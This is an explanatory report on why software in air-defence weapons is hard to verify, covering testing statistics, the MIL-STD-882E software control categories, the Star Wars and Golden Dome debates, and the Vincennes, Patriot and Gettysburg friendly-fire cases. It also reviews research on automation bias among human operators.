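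A new battlefield has a similar effect even if the code is unchanged. Suppose a program has passed 30,000 trials, 300 of them under heavy jamming. The full set of trials supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but the jammed trials alone support only a rate below 1 in 100. If the enemy then jams half of all engagements, the test results are consistent with one failure in every 200 engagements, 50 times the rate in the test report. The Patriot battery at Dhahran had the same problem when it ran for days instead of hours.

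### What the US safety standard requires

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012) accepts that software failure rates cannot be measured the way hardware failure rates are, and calls the probability that a software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine. Instead, it bases the amount of checking on how bad the result could be and how much control the software has. A hazard that could kill one person falls in the worst class, "catastrophic", along with one that could kill a hundred.

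For a catastrophic hazard, the five software control categories work out like this:

| Category | What the software does | What the developers must analyse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nobody can step in safely in time | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays a warning on which an operator must act at once | The same |
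| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent safeguards against each hazard | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4. Influential | Informs the operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | Requirements and architecture |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no bearing on safety | Nothing |

The first four also need in-depth safety testing.

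The table shows that adding a human operator to a system only sometimes reduces the checks its software must undergo. A human on the loop puts the software in category 2 at best, which requires the same checks as category 1 where someone could die. A human in the loop can move the software to category 3. The developers may then skip the analysis of the code itself, which is where a fault like the Patriot's truncated clock value would show up.

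But category 3 requires independent safeguards and more than one source of the critical information. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, take "independent" to mean that the controllers must get their data from different sources, decide separately and fail separately. An operator who sees only the word "hostile" from the software under assessment does not meet that test. On this strict reading, such software belongs in category 2 or even 1, and the operator's presence justifies no reduction.

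Category 4 seems wrong for target-recommendation software when the operator's refusal is the only thing preventing a bad strike. Although the software only informs, category 4 is for software that needs no operator action to avoid an accident. Programs may classify it differently in practice. Tran and colleagues found almost no guidance on how to assign the categories, and suggest starting every function at category 1 until the evidence justifies a less strict one.

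The standard also lets a program office leave the category 1 checks incomplete if it records a "high" risk. The office's manager can then either pay for the checks or ask a senior official to accept the risk. However, the Department of Defense ranks procedures and training, such as telling an operator to "check carefully", last among ways to reduce a hazard, and says developers should avoid relying on them alone where someone could die.

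The 2012 standard is still in use, with amendments. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1, Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the September 2023 amendment as current. In a set of Pentagon slides titled *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a revision F would follow if approved. The Air Force (2026) still used the amended 2012 text in a local safety supplement dated May 1, so a successor had probably not come out by then.

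### The "Star Wars" dispute

A well-known argument about whether anyone could trust weapon software took place in 1985. Two years earlier, President Reagan had proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles called the Strategic Defense Initiative, popularly known as "Star Wars". David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, joined a panel on the computing the shield would need and resigned in June 1985.

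In a set of essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good grounds to trust the software for a missile defense system, though he did not claim it was impossible to write. The designers would have to tell warheads from decoys without knowing what either would look like. The enemy would destroy or jam parts of the network, and no one could predict which parts. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for, and that war would be over too quickly for people to intervene or for programmers to fix anything. Other large military programs become dependable through years of use and correction, which this one would never get. Parnas argued that mathematical proof would not help either, because it needs a precise specification and nobody knew enough to write one.

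The panel he had left, known as the Eastport Study Group, answered in December 1985. It agreed that the software for the early designs would be too complex, but it blamed the designs' reliance on tight central coordination. If the shield consisted of many battle stations that worked largely by themselves and exchanged little information, the panel argued, engineers could test a few stations thoroughly and infer how the whole would behave. The drawback would be some waste, as when two stations fire at the same missile.

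The same reasoning applied to the radar tracks in the earlier example, which are easy to test only if the program keeps them separate. The argument is sound but limited. Parnas replied in a 1987 essay that the stations would not really be separate, because they would depend on one another's data to follow warheads and distinguish them from decoys. He added that each station's software would itself be a large and difficult program.

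If three layers of missile defence each stop 90 percent of warheads and fail independently, 1 in 1,000 warheads gets through. But if all three use the same software to tell warheads from decoys, they can all mistake a new decoy for a warhead, or a warhead for a decoy. The second and third layers then add almost no protection against that mistake. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that even separately written software could share such a mistake.

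Eastport was probably right that a decentralised design makes more of the system testable. It had no answer to Parnas's point about the enemy, since testing every station against simulated Soviet decoys would cover only the decoys that Americans had imagined. The United States never built the shield, so the disagreement was never settled in practice.

### Golden Dome

The question has come back with Golden Dome, the missile shield for the US homeland that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) traces Golden Dome's planned orbital data centres to Brilliant Pebbles, a later Star Wars plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own sensors and computer. That design was highly decentralised, while Golden Dome relies more on the links between its parts. According to the same article, SpaceX is building nearly every layer,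 which is a reason to check carefully for faults that the layers share.

Officials seem to agree that software is the hard part. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported in August that the first large Golden Dome tests concentrated on command-and-control software. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said they were also meant to check connections between sensors and weapons that may differ from today's. The command system may spread if it works. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that US forces overseas could adopt it. Those forces would deal with different aircraft, allies and jamming, so evidence from homeland tests would only partly apply.

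On September 14, 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, said that in peacetime command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop", with more and more automation as the threat accelerates (quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior leaders see a key role for AI. Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme, but write that assigning interceptors to missiles in a large attack will leave no time for a human decision on each shot.

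This arrangement makes sense because a defensive system that waits for human approval during a mass attack might respond too slowly to be useful. But it means that people will supervise the software most closely in quiet conditions, where it has been running every day, and least in a major attack, where it has never run. By the logic of MIL-STD-882E, developers should check the software from the beginning as rigorously as its most automated mode requires, even if an operator will supervise it in peacetime.

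Golden Dome has advantages over the 1985 plan. Several of the weapons it could use already exist and have track records, and simulation is far better. These advantages help against known missiles, but Parnas's objection that the attack would be unknown and the battle too fast for repairs still applies.

### Moderate reliability and human error

Testing weapon software can still be useful. Butler and Finelli class a failure rate between one per thousand hours and one per ten million as "moderate", and ordinary testing can verify rates in a good part of that range. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly says that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". For many weapons, commanders need only a modest level. A defence system that stops 90 percent of missiles may be well worth having, and testers can establish that rate with a few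 dozen good trials.

That argument supports the shield's reliability but has little bearing on its safety. Shooting down an airliner causes a new harm, whereas missing a missile only fails to stop an attack the enemy has already launched. The acceptable rate of airliner shootdowns is therefore far lower, and showing that the shield meets it requires far more testing.

The better reply is that software should be compared with people, who also make mistakes. In a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Swain and Guttmann estimated the rate of many routine slips, such as choosing the wrong control, at about 3 in 1,000. If testers have established under realistic conditions that a program makes fewer than 1 error in 10,000 when identifying aircraft, refusing to use it because it lacks a billion-hour guarantee could lead to more deaths.

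Comparing weapon software with people is right in principle, but the comparison has to use the same task and conditions, and the software has to be tested together with its operator, because that is how it will be used in the field. Rare human errors take as many trials to measure as rare machine errors. Every copy of a program will also make the same mistake, whereas mistakes usually differ from crew to crew.

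### What proof can and cannot add

Formal proof avoids the sampling problem. Engineers write down precisely what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical argument that the code does it for every possible input. A successful proof can exclude whole classes of fault, such as programs that overwrite their own memory or two processes that wait for each other forever. It could also exclude Fire Enable and Fire Disable arriving in the wrong order, if the proof's assumptions about the network are true.

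The classic example of proving software correct is seL4, the small core of an operating system. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof covering about 8,700 lines of code, which took around 20 person-years, including the tools. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA later sponsored the use of seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. A team of hired attackers, given control of one part of the computer, could not break into the parts that flew the aircraft. Johnson and Butler had argued in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it, and seL4 supports their argument. Nobody could have proved 14 million lines of existing warship code correct.

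AI is greatly reducing the labour of proving software correct. In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, described how an AI agent had rewritten zlib, a widely used data-compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. The agent also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, tested the program on millions of malformed inputs. He found no memory errors in the proved code, but found a crash in an archive reader that the proof had not covered and a memory error in the underlying Lean software. Nobody appears to have published anything comparable for a weapon's complete fire-control program.

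Making proofs easier to produce will not remove Parnas's objection about specifications. Engineers distinguish *verification*, checking that software meets its specification, from *validation*, checking that the specification fits the real task. Proof is a form of verification. The specification for compression software is one sentence and obviously right. "Engage only hostile aircraft" is just as short, but "hostile" has no mathematical definition in terms of radar echoes. Engineers have to substitute criteria they can define, such as speed, route and a missing IFF reply. A computer can then prove that the software applies those criteria perfectly, even though a friendly jet with a broken transponder can meet all of them.

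## What happened when crews supervised automated air defences?

In 1988, 2003 and 2024, US air defences fired on an Iranian airliner and four friendly military jets while trained people were watching the screens. In 1988 the computers of the cruiser USS Vincennes held correct data on the airliner, but the ship's crew believed something different. In 2003 Patriot battery software misclassified two aircraft as missiles, and nobody stopped the launches. In 2024 the crew of another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, relied on identification equipment without knowing it had failed.

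### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with about 290 people on board. Both civilian and military aircraft used the airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. About seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the airliner, a missile from the Vincennes hit it, killing everyone on board. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had turned a key to release the missiles, so a human was in the loop.

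Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. He had the ship's data tapes, which recorded what the Aegis system held on each aircraft second by second. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, set the tapes beside the crew's testimony (times are in GMT):

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in Aegis (feet) | What the crew did |
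|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | Tracked an aircraft already labelled "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Reported a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reported, soon afterwards, that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | Fired two missiles |

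The airliner climbed the whole way, but as it came within about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who passed target data to the senior officers over a voice circuit, began announcing that it was descending. Three others on watch also believed this.

The F-14 label probably came from an IFF setting. Only military aircraft replied in Mode II, while airliners used Mode III. The operator's equipment accepted replies from one selected area, which did not move with the tracked aircraft. The operator set it over Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered the query, and unusual atmospheric conditions that morning could have carried its signal to the ship. The operator saw a Mode II reply, linked it to the airliner and announced an F-14, although Aegis never attached a Mode II reply to that track.

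The large screens in front of Rogers could not show the aircraft's altitude in real time. A small readout at each console could, but Rogers relied on the air-warfare officer beside him, who relied on the voice reports. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that a quick look at the officer's own readout would have shown the aircraft climbing.

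Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. During the engagement, one of the ship's guns fouled, the ship made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots, and the gunboats took most of his attention. He had authority because his superior had agreed by radio that he could fire after a warning. He also had the means to refuse, and he let the aircraft pass the 20-mile line because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Of the four conditions for control, understanding failed, and he had little time to correct it.

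Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have decided whether the ship fired, because so much else about the aircraft looked threatening. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crist's view fits the findings better. Fogarty listed the reported descent among the main grounds for firing and called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. He concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on information from the ship's computers.

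Nobody has fully explained why the crew reported a descent. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously bend new data to fit what they already expect. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have read out the airliner's decreasing distance and been misheard as giving its altitude. Ding describes a later reconstruction in which the error came from a change in track numbers. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then automatically switched to 4131, the number the nearby frigate USS Sides had given it. The old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman, so anyone who asked the computer about 4474 would have got data on a descending aircraft.

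Fogarty's timeline gives the track-number account some support. At 06:52 a console operator called up track number 4474 for five seconds, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. The ship's report after the shootdown put the airliner's speed at 445 knots, although Aegis had recorded about 385. The similarity could be a coincidence, and it does not show that the people who announced the descent had looked up the old number.

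The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. Two of its crew thought it was an Iranian pilgrimage flight, and its captain judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the airliner was not flying towards his ship.

The first public account repeated the Vincennes crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said the aircraft had been diving, at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty contradicted him on each point. Without the tapes, Fogarty would have had much less evidence to contradict several witnesses who agreed with one another.

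### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew members. A Patriot radar later locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. About a week after the first shootdown, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The software had apparently classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

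The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, and the board warns in its public summary that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. But it found that the military identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had performed very poorly. The same fault had come up in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it.

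Commanders also tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft routinely shared what they detected, but the links and the software for matching their tracks were inadequate, and a battery could be "very much alone". Even its best connection, to its battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak. The crew therefore had little independent evidence for checking the software's label. The battery's procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

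The British inquiry into the Tornado, which Ding quotes, found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They lacked enough time and understanding. Their authority and means to stop a launch were probably weak too, since the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions.

Ding points to "ghost tracks" in the F/A-18 case. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine into what looked like a ballistic missile's path. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established. One of Ding's two sources is a 2004 paper with "an informed guess" in its title.

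The Patriots also did their main job, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements were clear successes and one was a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Of the 11 occasions when Patriots fired, two, or about 18 percent, were friendly-fire incidents. Ding puts the share at 25 percent of 12 engagements, but that count includes the F-16, which no Patriot fired at.

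### Why rare mistakes can produce many false alarms

During the 30-day campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the enemy launched nine ballistic missile attacks. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile attack.

Suppose the software recognises every real missile and misreads 1 friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. That sounds like an excellent record. But 41,000 ÷ 10,000 is about 4, so over the campaign there would be about four false alarms beside nine real ones. Nearly a third of the alarms would point at friendly aircraft:

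| Sorties misread as missiles | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

How far an operator should believe an alarm depends on both the software's error rate and how common real missiles are, which is called the base-rate problem. In a war with 500 incoming missiles and 5,000 friendly sorties, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce half a false alarm on average. About one alarm in a thousand would be false, so a crew that trusted the software would nearly always be right. The Defense Science Board noted that the Patriot's automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks of that kind. In Iraq, many friendly aircraft were flying, so the same procedures became far more dangerous even if the software was no less accurate.

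The 1-in-10,000 rate is only an illustration. The Patriots shot down 2 aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about 1 in 20,000, but that rate excludes any false alarms that did not end in a launch. One pilot quoted by Ding complained that Patriots locked on to friendly aircraft "on a regular basis". A lock-on does not always mean that the software had classified the aircraft as a missile, but it suggests that there were close calls besides the two shootdowns.

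Each flight could also pass many batteries. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 batteries in the field, Patriots might observe friendly aircraft millions of times. If every sortie gave 50 batteries a chance to misread it, there would be about 2 million chances for error, and limiting false alarms to four would require an error rate of 1 in 500,000. By the rule of three, testers would need 1.5 million realistic trials without a mistake to support a claim that the system met that rate.

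Operators can reduce the number of wrong attacks, but only if they have evidence that the software lacks or has ignored. For example, a crew that could check flight plans and reject nine out of ten false alarms would cut four wrong attacks to fewer than one.

The Vincennes crew faced a similar problem. More than 1,000 civilian flights crossed the Persian Gulf each week, and ten were due out of Bandar Abbas that day. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been five months earlier. Iranian F-14s had also been flying from the airfield that week, so the aircraft could reasonably have been an F-14, but before the false IFF report it was much more likely to be an airliner. Rogers's published reasons for firing include the arrival of the F-14s and warnings of an attack over the July 4 weekend, but not how often airliners flew that route.

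### USS Gettysburg and the two F/A-18s

Late on December 21, 2024 (GMT), the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman was recovering its jets in the Red Sea after strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, was responsible for defending the carrier's strike group from air attack. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

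Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. the Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18s, which its crew had mistaken for cruise missiles. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which quotes extensively from the Navy's investigation report.

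The ship's display tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of friendly. Friendly ships and aircraft share their positions over a data network called Link 16, which had been unreliable for weeks and was down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The IFF also had several intermittent faults. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that it sometimes showed out-of-date replies, left out the newest military code or failed to match replies with tracks from other sensors. The people on watch didn't know that the IFF was not working, so they didn't realise that the lack of a friendly reply was almost no evidence of whether a jet was friendly.

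The crew lacked other information too. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. Commanders had switched some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the captain. Some radio messages about returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft had already landed.

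The investigators believed the captain still had enough information to avoid firing. They found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly (The Washington Times, 2025). They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrote that action at several levels could have prevented it (Washington Examiner, *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*). Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that people up and down the chain of command had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is close to automation bias.

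Press accounts of the redacted investigation don't report how long the captain had to decide, but they do describe attempts to stop the shooting. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the crew had identified as a cruise missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, did not tell anyone to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard.

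The delay did not cause the first shootdown. Both missiles had left the ship by 11:26, and only an order given within seconds could have prevented even the second launch. The delay mattered more for the third jet, which no cease-fire order protected during those minutes. Accounts of the second missile differ. The aircrew saw its motor burn out before it passed them, while The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated", so it is unclear whether anyone on the ship helped to stop it. The crews of both the Gettysburg and the Vincennes lacked understanding, but on the Gettysburg the means of stopping an attack also worked badly.

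The United States lost three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. Reports attribute the loss to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, so it is weak evidence about crews supervising automated air defences. No final official finding appears to have come out by early December.

### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

The two services gave their crews different roles. Patriot crews in 2003 were expected to step in if a largely automatic system went wrong. On an Aegis cruiser, officers identified the target and the captain decided whether to fire, although Aegis can engage by itself if the captain enables that mode. Crowe wrote after the Vincennes inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge this themselves.

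| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis in 1988 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to fire | Largely automatic procedure, with operators watching | The ship's captain |
| Who could check the label | The crew, and battalion headquarters over a sometimes weak link | A large watch team, nearby ships and senior officers by radio |
| What went wrong | The software mistook aircraft for missiles | The crew contradicted correct data (1988); the crew relied on faulty identification equipment (2024) |

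The Defense Science Board wanted the Army to involve operators more, which would bring it closer to the Navy's practice. That was sensible in a sky full of friendly aircraft, but the Vincennes case shows that extra people can add little. One officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. The false report of a descent, which reached him through the same team, influenced him more. His superior's approval was not an independent check, because the superior's headquarters had no usable live data link and had only the information the Vincennes gave it.

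We can't tell from these cases which service had the safer system, because nobody has published a count of friendly flights near Aegis ships to compare with the 41,000 sorties over Iraq. A Navy officer told TWZ that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the recent sustained combat operations, and the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by the night of the shootdown. Crews must have made many correct decisions that no inquiry examined.

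The Navy also changed how it judged its captains. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used, and recommended no discipline. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare officer, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn. The Gettysburg investigators measured the captain's decision against all the information available to him. Rogers's decision might well have failed that stricter test, because consoles a few feet away showed the correct altitude. The Gettysburg's captain left his post in January 2025, at the end of what The Washington Times calls a standard two-year tour. The Navy says it took accountability actions but has not published them.

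### Were the accidents inevitable?

In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents whatever their operators do, because their parts interact in unexpected ways (complexity) and faults spread before anyone can intervene (tight coupling). In Ding's summary of the theory, tight coupling calls for central control, while complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot, and no organisation can fully provide both. The political scientist Scott Sagan later applied the idea to nuclear weapons. A rival school studied aircraft carriers and submarines with excellent safety records and concluded that good organisations can prevent such accidents by deferring to experienced people and learning from small failures. Ding traces many accidents to procurement and argues that both schools begin their analysis too late.

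The theory that accidents are inevitable is hard to test by looking only at accidents, but it does imply that their causes should have been difficult to foresee. The Patriot's ghost tracks fit this, if they were the cause, and so does the stray IFF reply on the Vincennes. There had been plenty of warning about other causes. Testers had already found that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing for weeks.

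The evidence for organisational failure is strongest for the Gettysburg, which had operated with its strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training together, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. A rough comparison with other ships also suggests that crews made a difference. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF software problem existed across the fleet, yet the Gettysburg is the only ship publicly known to have shot down a friendly jet in the Red Sea campaign. With only one shootdown, though, it could also be bad luck.

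On the Vincennes, Captain Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and left a less experienced officer in that officer's old post. Crist thought this had removed a check on the reports reaching Rogers, but that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen that effect.

Ding's explanation fits the Patriot best. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot units for decades, told him that an insect landing on one early control panel could change its settings, and that the Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley's laboratory set out to study whether crews were alert enough, but ended up warning against blaming them too much and pointing to faults in the original design.

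Ding's account of the Vincennes is based partly on the recollections of Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s. Jaffe recalls arguing for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers refused, so crews had to work this out by comparing successive altitude readings. Jaffe was speaking almost 50 years later, and he acknowledges that the managers had some good reasons, such as limited screen space and imprecise radar height measurements. The GAO also found that test crews could often work out when and from where a simulated attack would come, so the Navy had learned little about how crews would cope with a surprise attack.

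A better display might well have prevented the false report aboard the Vincennes. But the altitude was already on the air-warfare officer's console, so Ding probably goes too far in treating the crew's performance as mainly a product of design. His evidence that closer contact with users makes software safer is also limited. The one success among his cases is a program the Air Force used to schedule flights out of Kabul in 2021, which did not have to tell friends from enemies.

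The explanations can all be partly right about the same accident. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis across the fleet, which supports Ding's case that the software needed fixing. But the faulty IFF would have been much less dangerous if the watch team had known about it, because they could have treated each "unknown" aircraft as a possible friend. Several crew members told investigators that the IFF had often failed before, yet the watch team that night still expected it to work.

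## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Psychologists have studied lapses like that of the Gettysburg's watch team since the Second World War and have found several things that make people worse at checking. Each needs its own remedy. Rest, for example, can help a tired operator notice a fault, but a well-rested operator may still trust a faulty display.

### Attention, trust and skill

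According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, research on how well people keep watch over long periods began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth started studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory, people watched for small, occasional signals, such as a clock hand that jumped two steps instead of one. After about half an hour, they missed noticeably more of the signals.

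*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of experiments that followed. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, an interrupting telephone call or feedback on results could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Researchers still disagree about whether tired watchers see signals less well, become less willing to report them or stop looking. Rare signals are also harder to catch. In one experiment, the share of displays containing a target varied from 2 to 36 percent, and people found a smaller proportion of the targets when fewer displays contained one. Someone supervising good software may have to catch an error that occurs only once in several weeks.

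People trust a machine more as its record improves, and usually they should. If a program is right 999 times in 1,000, nearly all the effort of checking it is wasted. But an operator who learns on ordinary days that checking is pointless will probably check less on an unusual day too. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the software therefore reduces the number of errors but can make those that remain harder to catch.

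People who rarely do a task by hand may also lose the ability to judge whether a machine has done it properly. There is little direct evidence for this, and it comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured the effect. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before or after their centres introduced software that points out growths. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of the earlier patients and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The study was not randomized, so a change in who came for examination could explain part of the drop.

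*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Even a rested and skilled operator can show it in the first minute of a shift. It leads to errors of commission, where the person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where the person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

### The simulated cockpit

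The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and they had to press buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always right.

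There were 100 events. The aid said nothing about six of them and gave a false instruction on another six.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False instructions obeyed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events, although both groups had the evidence on their screens. Yet they underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent.

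The group with the aid still did better overall. On the 88 events where the aid was right, they gave about 11 more correct responses than the other group, and on the remaining 12 they gave about 6 fewer. At those rates, the aid would stop being useful once it was wrong in about one event in five. But that calculation counts all mistakes equally. If obeying a false instruction means killing the wrong people, and missing an event means only a lost opportunity, the aid has to be right much more often to be worth having.

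Professional pilots have made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, and then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there.

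People's own accounts are therefore weak evidence of how carefully they check. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, no participant who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals. The pilots would probably have said something similar about the fire warning.

### Advice about aircraft and drone strikes

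Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After the participant answered, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst usually gave its own answer, which was right or wrong at random. The participant could then switch answers.

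Participants switched 23 percent of the time. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people who knew least about AI, 25 percent among those who knew somewhat more, and 16 percent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern fits that conclusion, but the differences are modest. The advice was often right, so switching was not necessarily a mistake, and these figures measure how much the adviser influenced people rather than how often it misled them.

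*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that a machine's advice had much greater influence. Participants saw eight aerial images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded all participants that mistakes could kill children.

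| | 135 people, in person | 423 people, online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

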